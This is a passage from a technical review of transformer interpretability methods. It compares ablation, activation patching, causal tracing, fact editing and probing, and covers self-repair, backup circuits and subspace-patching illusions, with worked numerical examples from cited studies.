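They studied one smaller model from each of the three families more closely. Ablating five neighbouring MLPs at the subject's tokens shifted answers about pictures strongly toward the text. It had much less effect when the prompt named the subject.

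There were two possible reasons. The MLPs might always contribute less for names than for pictures, or they might contribute less only after attention had read the conflicting statement. Paraselli and colleagues compared three runs to find out:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the whole prompt normally.
2. In the masked run, the tokens for the subject can't attend to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. The last position still can.
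3. In the control run, the same mask is in place, but the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens are reset to their values from the clean run.

Each run's score is the log-probability of the learned answer minus that of the text's answer. Suppose the score is −2 in the clean run, 3 in the masked run and −1.5 in the control run. The mask moves the score by 5, and resetting the MLPs in the control run undoes 4.5 of that, so most of the effect of attention passes through the MLPs.

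For subjects named in text, the real results had this pattern in all three models. The mask caused a large shift toward the learned answer, and resetting the MLPs removed most of that shift. For pictures, both interventions had little effect. Ablating attention alone would have shown only the total shift, not how much of it depends on the MLPs.

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention detects the conflict and suppresses the MLPs' recall of the learned fact. The control run alone doesn't quite establish suppression. In the clean run, the subject's tokens already contain information from the false statement, so their MLPs might promote the false answer rather than just fail to promote the true one. Resetting those MLPs would have the same effect in either case. Suppression is the better explanation because ablating them had comparatively little effect, whereas it should have moved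 the model toward the learned answer if they strongly promoted the false one.

With pictures, attention seems to fail to suppress the MLPs because the model recognises the pictures too late. When Paraselli and colleagues copied the residual streams at the picture's tokens from later layers into the first layer, the rate of learned answers fell close to the rate for names. In Gemma-3-27B, where the rates for names and pictures differed little or not at all, attention suppressed the MLPs in both cases.

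The mechanism doesn't cover every kind of fact. For questions about birth years, ablating the MLPs didn't move the models toward the text at all. The experiments also used only models that handle images, so text-only models may resolve conflicts differently. But where the mechanism operates, MLPs supply the learned fact and attention affects whether they do so, so their contributions to the answer aren't independent.

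### When the text is merely irrelevant

A passage can weaken a learned answer without contradicting it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give this example for "The capital of Germany is":

| Sentence before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
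| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |

The longer sentence about computers does almost as much damage as the false statement.

Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. At "Germany", the MLPs promoted words associated with Germany, and an irrelevant sentence barely changed this effect. The MLPs also promoted words associated with computers at "Computers". MLPs thus add learned associations to both relevant and irrelevant words, and the loss of support for "Berlin" doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost its knowledge of Germany.

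They next examined how information reaches the last position. In the middle third of the layers, they replaced the outputs of all attention heads at that position with those from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the models, this restored 41% to 90% of the logit that the correct answer had lost. It failed in Qwen2.5-7B. In that model, the short irrelevant sentences raised the correct answer's logit on average. Longer passages lowered it, and the intervention made that loss slightly worse.

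Also restoring the MLP outputs in the same layers raised recovery by 6 to 15 percentage points in Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL, but lowered it by 15 to 18 points in Pythia-6.9B. Most of the recoverable damage in these layers therefore involved attention, even though the answer came from training.

When Kukreja and colleagues stopped the same heads from attending to the irrelevant words from the last position, the logit rose by at most 0.17, so the heads didn't do this damage mainly by attending to those words. The text must have changed the heads' outputs in other ways, for example by altering the streams at the question's own tokens. Replacing the outputs isn't a usable remedy, because it requires a second run without the irrelevant text. It also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful text in the four models and 33% in Qwen.

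To find a more selective intervention, they ranked heads by how much each attended to irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer. These "intrusion heads" wrote more of the irrelevant words into the final stream, but the output that came from those words hardly lowered the score of "Berlin". The score fell mostly because the rest of the prompt contributed less.

They then chose about ten such heads per model, leaving out those most involved in retrieving useful evidence, and blocked their attention from the last position to the added text. On four tasks with distracting material, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The main results list a 63% recovery for the medical task PubMedQA, but an appendix table lists 45%, which would lower the average to about 52%. On HotpotQA, eight irrelevant passages cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and blocking the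 heads raised it to 47%. With four passages, accuracy was 44% with or without blocking.

Blocking the heads works without a second run, but it blocks relevant and irrelevant text alike. When the prompt contained both, blocking a related set of twenty heads from attending to anything before the question made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

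## Backup routes and compensation after ablation

When a component of a trained transformer is ablated, later components receive a changed residual stream and often change their own outputs, which can preserve part of the behaviour. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important attention head or MLP look dispensable. Inferring a component's role from an ablation usually assumes that no other route masks or inflates the effect, and self-repair is the main threat to that assumption.

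### Early findings

The best-known case is the name task in GPT-2 small, where researchers found the backup name movers in 2022 by ablating the main ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name movers lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

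In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another and called this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLPs that lower the score of the highest-scoring word. If an ablation removes that word's lead, these MLPs lower its score less, which restores part of the lead.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to the final normalisation and partly to a small number of MLP neurons. They concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. To see how normalisation contributes, suppose the logit difference is 4, a head contributes 1 of it, and ablating the head shrinks the norm of the final residual stream by 10%. Normalisation then scales up what remains by 1/0.9, so the difference is 3.33 instead of 3, and the head appears to contribute only 0.67.

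### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They asked four models, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. The experiment went as follows:

1. They identified a "core" in each model, one or two MLP neurons that carry much of the verdict. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the whole model's effect on the verdict.
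2. They set the core to a series of values between and beyond its values on the two statements.
3. At each value, they measured how much another component contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement and recording how far the verdict's logit difference fell. (For the partner statement, they moved the core by the same amount in the opposite direction.)

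To compare values across prompts, they convert each one into a dose. Let $a$ be the core's activation on the current prompt, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint of the two. Setting the core to a value $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint between them. The dose therefore measures how much of the signal that separates the two prompts is left, and its direction.

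The scale also applies to the head from the earlier example, which adds 2.5 to the logit difference on garage prompts and 1.5 on kitchen prompts. On a garage prompt, mean ablation is a dose of 0, resampling from a kitchen prompt is a dose of −1, and zero ablation is a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and quadruples its size. On a kitchen prompt, zero ablation is a dose of +4, so it quadruples the signal that the experimenter meant to remove.

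### Components that push back before any ablation

For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues found that another component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to the core. When the core's signal shrinks, a component with positive $\gamma$, called a relay, supports the verdict less, and one with negative $\gamma$, called a counterweight, supports it more.

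They tested 81 small units that the core could influence, such as single MLP neurons and single output channels of attention heads. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B had a net contribution of −2.1 in the unmodified model, which rose through zero to +3.9 as the dose fell.

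On this account, the neuron in layer 38 opposes the core's signal all the time, and ablating the core removes that signal, so nothing in the network has to detect damage and switch on. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at one token. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't predict what happens at the dose of −4 in the garage example. All the units had output vectors that promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, and a different selection could give a different mix of counterweights and relays. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit the half doses as well as a line does. Any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, so the good fit may partly reflect how little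 the core's activation varies. The results are evidence against a sudden switch within that range, but much weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. Normalisation, for example, explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined, but could matter more in other tasks.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Backup heads compensated more and more, while copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of a copied word, weakened until they had almost no effect. The dose account predicts this kind of gradual release. A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still weakened, but the backup heads no longer compensated. The backup heads must therefore respond to something else that a full ablation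 changes, such as the output of a component in between. The law allows for indirect routes like this, but Ahmad and colleagues' method for predicting the size of $\gamma$ from the weights considers only the direct route.

### What a small ablation effect can mean

Suppose direct logit attribution gives a head a score of 3, but ablating the head lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3. At least two circuits could produce these numbers. In the first, a later component always cancels two thirds of what the head writes. In the second, a backup that normally contributes nothing adds 2 when the head is ablated.

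| Components removed | Logit difference with standing opposition | Logit difference with a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| the head | 3 | 3 |
| the later component | 6 | 4 |
| both | 3 | 1 |

With standing opposition, a later component cancels 2 of the head's contribution of 3 in the intact model. The ablation correctly measures the remaining net benefit of 1, and the attribution score overstates the head's importance. With a dormant backup, the intact model gets the full 3 from the head, so the ablation understates the head's part in the normal computation. A small ablation effect is therefore no reason to assume that a backup has hidden a large one.

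Both later components count as counterweights under the dose law because each has a slope of −2. But "own" is 0 for the standing opponent and 2 for the dormant backup, so a negative slope alone doesn't show that a component opposes the signal in the intact model. Removing each component by itself does distinguish them, as the last two rows of the table show. The answer improves without the standing opponent and stays the same without the dormant backup.

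### Why patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two methods can disagree even when no component responds to any other. In this idealised model, component $i$ adds $c_i(x)$ to a decision score on prompt $x$, and the sign of the total decides the answer. Prompt A should give a positive score and prompt B a negative one. If we patch the component's output from A into B, or delete it from B, the score on B changes by

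$$\text{patching: } c_i(A) - c_i(B) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on the size of its contribution on one of them, and either of these can be large while the other is small.

Khemais constructs a case in which every patch flips the answer and no ablation does. Two components each add 1 to the score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, for totals of 2 and −1. Patching either component's value from A into B raises the score on B by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting either one raises it by 0.5, to −0.5, which doesn't. Each component is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even though neither compensates for the other's deletion. Deletion can also have the larger effect. A component that adds 20.5 on A and 19.5 on B changes the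 score on B by 1 when patched and by 19.5 when deleted.

The theorem is about deletion, which corresponds to zero ablation. If the experimenter replaces the component's output with its average over the two prompts, the score on B changes by

$$\frac{c_i(A) + c_i(B)}{2} - c_i(B) = \frac{c_i(A) - c_i(B)}{2}$$

This is always half the effect of patching. In the idealised model, setting the dose to 0 therefore removes the mismatch between the two quantities, though a patch can still flip an answer that the weaker intervention does not change.

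In a standard layer, ablating an attention head changes the input to the MLP that follows it, but ablating the MLP doesn't affect the heads in that layer. The measured effect of an attention sublayer therefore includes part of the effect of its layer's MLP, but not the reverse, so the two are not measured on equal terms. This particular imbalance doesn't occur in parallel layers like Pythia's. Khemais derives an exact expression for the MLP's response to the ablation. Across 39 ablations of small transformers, the additive model's predictions tended to be worse when this response was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

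### Interaction effects

The direction of a patch matters for a similar reason. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities, and that the gap between them is an interaction effect. Write $Y(r, m)$ for the output when the component has its value from run $m$ and the rest of the model starts from run $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

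$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For a component in the earlier backup circuit, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for one in the joint circuit, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative interaction means the rest of the model can partly replace the component, and a positive one means the component needs the rest of the model to have its effect.

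Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction vanishes if later layers respond linearly, and that its maximum size depends on how far apart the clean and corrupted activations are. Their measurements fit this. On the name task in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92) when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.51 with less similar prompts, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

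Noising and denoising each miss some of the heads in the circuit, so neither ranking is reliable alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising misses the backup name movers because of negative interactions. Denoising gives scores near zero to the heads that detect repeated names, because those heads matter only when other heads in the circuit are also active.

Changing several components at once adds further interactions among every pair, every group of three and so on. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit with those from corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. So when the circuit's heads were corrupted, the other 118 heads made the answer worse instead of compensating for the damage. An ablation can therefore overstate a circuit's importance as well as understate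 it.

### Attention as a secondary route

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, give an example of attention and an MLP sharing a task unequally. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or last token of a short string, with examples in the prompt showing which rule applied. They trained one group of models mostly on copy-last problems at first and on an even mix of both kinds by the end.

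In these models, mean-ablating the second attention sublayer cut copy-first accuracy to about 2% but left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%. The denoising experiment used corrupted prompts whose example answers followed the other rule. Restoring the input used to compute the second attention sublayer's keys partly recovered copy-last, and restoring the input to the second MLP recovered most of it. Attention in that layer can therefore help with copy-last, but accuracy stays high without it. An experimenter who only patched might list this sublayer as part of the copy-last mechanism, although they would leave it out if they had only ablated it.

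A second group of models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. In the 22 of 100 that learned both tasks well, restoring the same attention input recovered both tasks completely, and restoring the MLP's input recovered neither. Both groups had the same architecture and tasks, so the order of training alone changed which sublayer the models relied on. The results also show that the answer to a copying problem can depend mainly on an MLP.

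### Different layers for different tests

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the three attention heads in each layer on tables in which one column was $a \times b + c$. Ablating head 2 had its largest effect at layer 0, about five times that of any other head at any layer, but patching it had its largest effect at layer 6.

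Head 2 at layer 0 and head 2 at layer 6 are probably separate components, because heads in different layers share only their number unless the transformer reuses its weights across layers. The result is best read as two findings: the model relies most on a head in layer 0, and a head in layer 6 is better at restoring the prediction. Head 0 at layer 13 shows a more direct mismatch, since patching it moved the prediction by 0.228 standard deviations but ablating it had an effect of only 0.015. On a second dataset, the ablation effect of head 2 peaked at layer 16 instead of layer 0, so even the ablation results don't identify a single most important layer.

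### Relay tokens

A backup route can also run through other token positions. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text. They gave it an image followed by a yes-or-no question and stopped the last token from attending to the question in all 36 layers. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 53.2%.

The paper attributes the surviving accuracy to relay tokens, which sit between the question and the end of the prompt. They can still read the question, and the last token can read them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the relays. The drop is also larger than it looks. If guessing gives 50%, the model was only 8.8 points above chance, and the cut removed 5.6 of those points, or nearly two thirds. The relays account for at most the remaining 3.2 points.

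When the question came before the image, blocking the last token's attention to the question made almost no difference, while blocking its attention to the image lowered performance by 9.6 points. Abhinandan and colleagues also show that a question placed first changes the residual streams at the image tokens, so those tokens could relay information about the question to the answer. That possibility undermines their conclusion that the model computes its answer from the question only when the question comes last.

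To test whether intermediate tokens relay information from the question to the answer position, an experimenter can cut the question's links to those tokens, first with the direct link from the question to the answer position open and then with it closed. If cutting the links to the intermediate tokens affects the answer only when the direct link is closed, the relays are a backup. Cutting every link out of the question at once would be uninformative, because the model would have no access to the question.

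### Redundant retrieval of facts

Models also retrieve learned facts through several routes. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer "German". All the other layers up to that point received activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name instead.

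| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average last layer needed | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts with a different set that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer needed in the alternative set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The alternative sets contained more layers and reached deeper into the network. The model may therefore still recall a fact after one early layer is ablated, even if it normally retrieves the fact there. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses the deeper layers to retrieve facts in an ordinary run, or only when an intervention forces it to. They also treated each layer as a unit, so the redundancy could be in the MLPs, in attention or in both.

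### Which ablations can rule out another route

An experimenter who already suspects that one component backs up another can test this by ablating both together, as in the last row of the earlier table. Finding an unknown backup is harder because there are so many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of components that the experimenter already considers important. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the important set in place and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the earlier table, removing the dormant backup has an effect of 0 when the important head is present and 2 when it is absent, so the backup ranks high. The size of the effect of removing the standing opponent falls from 2 to 0, so the opponent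 ranks low. Testing 141 candidates twice, plus two reference runs, takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set.

On the name task, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best attribution score computed from the intact model, it did so 67% of the time. The 94% figure depended on which heads were removed first. It fell to about 40%, worse than chance, after removing other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, so their experiments couldn't reveal an MLP that takes over from a head. That case matters most for determining how attention and MLP layers divide the work.

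Freezing the heads suspected of compensating tests compensation more directly. After removing the main name movers, Gong and colleagues held these heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't change in response to the removal. The logit difference then fell sharply. However, this method creates an artificial combination of activations, because the frozen heads produce the same outputs as when the name movers were working.

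Cumulative ablation, which Yan used on attention in the addition task, does not require a list of suspected backup components and takes one set of runs per starting layer. It works best for showing that a type of sublayer is unnecessary beyond some layer, because a collapse in performance could also come from general damage to the model. To show that late MLPs are necessary for addition, an experimenter would have to ablate them as a group and compare the drop in performance with the drop on a control task that needs the same late layers but no addition.

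## Information present at a layer but not computed there

Patching the residual stream after a layer can change the answer even if that layer contributed nothing, because the stream also holds everything that earlier layers wrote. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, separated the layer's own contribution from what it received in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. At seven of these layers, they replaced the whole stream, the attention output alone or the MLP output alone, and counted how often the model switched to the other kind of response:

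| Layer | Whole stream | Attention output only | MLP output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

At layer 24, patching either sublayer alone produced no more than 24% of the effect of the full patch. Wen and colleagues conclude that most of the signal came from earlier layers, and they call layer 24 a "leverage point" rather than the place where the model computes the signal.

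The numbers don't quite establish this reading, although it is the most natural one. A switch is all or nothing, so if it requires new outputs from both sublayers, as in the joint circuit described earlier, patching either one alone produces no switch, even if layer 24 created the entire signal. Patching both outputs together while leaving the incoming stream alone would rule this out, but Wen and colleagues don't report that test. Their decomposition also has no entries between layers 16 and 24, so it doesn't show which layers built the signal.

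### Four findings that are easy to confuse

| Finding | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the signal from the stream. | The signal is present, but the model may not use it. |
| Patching the whole stream moves the answer. | The stream carries something the answer depends on, whatever its source. |
| Patching one sublayer's output moves the answer. | That output can affect the answer, but the sublayer may only have repeated a signal it received. |
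| The signal is missing just before a sublayer and present just after it. | The sublayer put the signal there, by fetching it or by computing it. |

A hypothetical example shows how the first three can hold without the fourth. Suppose the stream entering layer 20 at the final token contains +2 if the parcel is in the garage and −2 if it is in the kitchen. Attention in layer 20 adds nothing, and the MLP adds half of what it receives. The logit difference between "garage" and "kitchen" is 3 in a garage run and −3 in a kitchen run. Patching the MLP's output from the garage run into the kitchen run changes the difference from −3 to −2 + 1 = −1, a recovery of 2/6, or 1/3. Patching the whole stream after the layer gives a recovery of 1.

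This MLP only amplifies a signal that was already in the stream. Patching the stream just before layer 20 also gives a recovery of 1, because the MLP then receives +2 and adds its +1 as usual. Without this second patch, an experimenter could easily report that the MLP helps compute where the parcel is.

### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Researchers have argued about this distinction most over learned facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used causal tracing, its noise-based version of patching, to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. The MLPs that mattered most were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

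They then tried to confirm this by editing. Their method, ROME, adds a rank-one matrix to the second matrix $W$ of one MLP, so that the vector $k$ that represents the subject produces a chosen output $v$:

$$(W + ab^\top)\,k = v$$

The experimenter picks $v$ so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits to the middle layers carried over best to related prompts, with a peak at the 18th layer. Meng and colleagues took the match as evidence that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

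The comparison relied on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}$$

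The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked, though the two should be positively correlated if tracing finds where a fact is stored. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, but editing within that range still worked.

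ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to be the full explanation.

They also tried tasks closer to what tracing measures. In the closest one, which they call Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the *right* answer when noise obscures the subject. Tracing predicted success to some extent on this task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

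A successful edit shows that a layer can write a new answer, not that it wrote the old one. The results of Hase and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against using successful edits to confirm a location than against tracing itself, which they still consider a reasonable method. Redundancy may also be part of the explanation, since Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have more than one set of layers that can retrieve them.

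Later editing methods still target early and middle MLPs. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET as successors to ROME that also build on the finding about these layers. The study repeated causal tracing on its own two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and made its edits there. This is a sensible choice of layer in practice, but it doesn't establish where the model stores each fact.

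### A patch that wakes an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a more specific explanation, which came out of work on patching single directions. A component's output usually carries several features, so experimenters may want to replace only one of them. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they change an activation $h$ to

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

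where $h'$ is the activation from the other run. Everything at a right angle to $v$ stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input $x$, the hidden units are $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from the input to the output.

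Now take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit $h_1$ and the dormant unit $h_2$. The hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ when $x = 1$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ in a second run with $x' = 5$. Patching the first run along $v$ with the value from the second adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run, although $h_3$ hasn't changed. The difference between the runs along $v$ comes entirely from $h_1$, but patching along $v$ also changes $h_2$, which affects the output.

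Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. So patching one direction can change the output even when patching the whole component doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and their signal to the name movers mostly concerns which of the two names came first. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but plays no notable part in the known circuit. It has 3,072 hidden activations and writes a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from the output. The researchers used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a direction that would reverse the name signal when patched:

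| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| a direction in the MLP's hidden activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of that effect. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the effect is little evidence of what this MLP learned.

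The residual-stream direction kept much more of its effect. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of it that the three main name movers can read, the fall was still 127.5%. They consider the residual stream safer for this kind of search because every signal at that position has to pass through it.

The same mechanism can explain why ROME works in so many layers. Its edit adds $(b \cdot h)\,a$ to the MLP's output. The vector $b$ only has to detect something that distinguishes the subject, and $a$ only has to push toward the new answer, so the edit can work even if the MLP never stored the old fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with single-direction interventions across a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

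### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so it is normal for a direction to have a disconnected part, and such a direction may still describe the computation correctly.

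Their main technical argument is that $h_3$, the true carrier in the small network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, they calculate that patching along the connected part gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

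This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and when $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which doesn't fit this calculation.) Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish between directions that affect the output of this small network. The network has only one output, so all these directions have connected parts along the same line, and the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes as easily as the others. The example shows how a dormant path can open, but it is too small to show whether the test can detect one. In GPT-2, the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

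Calling $h_3$ the true carrier is also questionable because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate the three hidden units so that the suspicious direction becomes the carrier instead of $h_3$. In GPT-2, this rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the rest of the residual stream. Anyone who treats the MLP as a separate unit has a reason to reject the rotation, but that reason comes from a view about which units matter, not from the patch.

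Wu and colleagues' criticism of the measurements is partly persuasive. They regard switching only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that a large relative fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the change makes no practical difference. However, the average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that three such components could together switch the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so those directions may not work for any other fact.

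Wu and colleagues also found that the MLPs carry almost no information about the order of the names, and neither group thinks the layer-8 MLP computes that information.

### Decodable information that the model may not use

A probe is even weaker evidence than a patch, because it doesn't change the model. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested the difference on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and the main models handled 20 types of bracket.

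Probes could partly recover two quantities from the stream: how many brackets were open (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure (0.35). The second layer's head also gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching open bracket. Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each:

- Removing the depth directions from the stream caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions of the task.
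- Removing the two main distance directions caused no loss either, while removing two random directions cost about 20 percentage points.
- Stopping the head from attending to the matching bracket cost 96.7 points on the harder versions, while blocking a random position cost 1.4.

Sharma and colleagues accept that attention probably does use depth and distance. The probes read the stream from the final layer, after the second head has computed its attention pattern. A null result from an ablation applies only to components that read the stream after the point of ablation, so if the researchers also removed the directions at the final layer, they could only have tested whether later steps use them. In an appendix, they removed the corresponding directions from the head's queries and keys instead, and its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

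They also changed the type of an open bracket, so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, and patched the clean stream back in at the position of the prediction. Patching recovered nothing before the second layer's attention and 100% immediately after it. The 100% was guaranteed, because no later step in a two-layer model brings in information from other positions. The 0% is the informative result, because it shows that the necessary information had not yet reached that position.

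The layer that did the computation also varied between training runs. One additional model solved the bracket task with its first layer's attention instead. On a simple task of matching verbs to subjects, blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used its first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked attention to the subject in both layers.

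Darade and Thorat tested decodable information on their base-conversion task, in which a model has to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. If $D$ is the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

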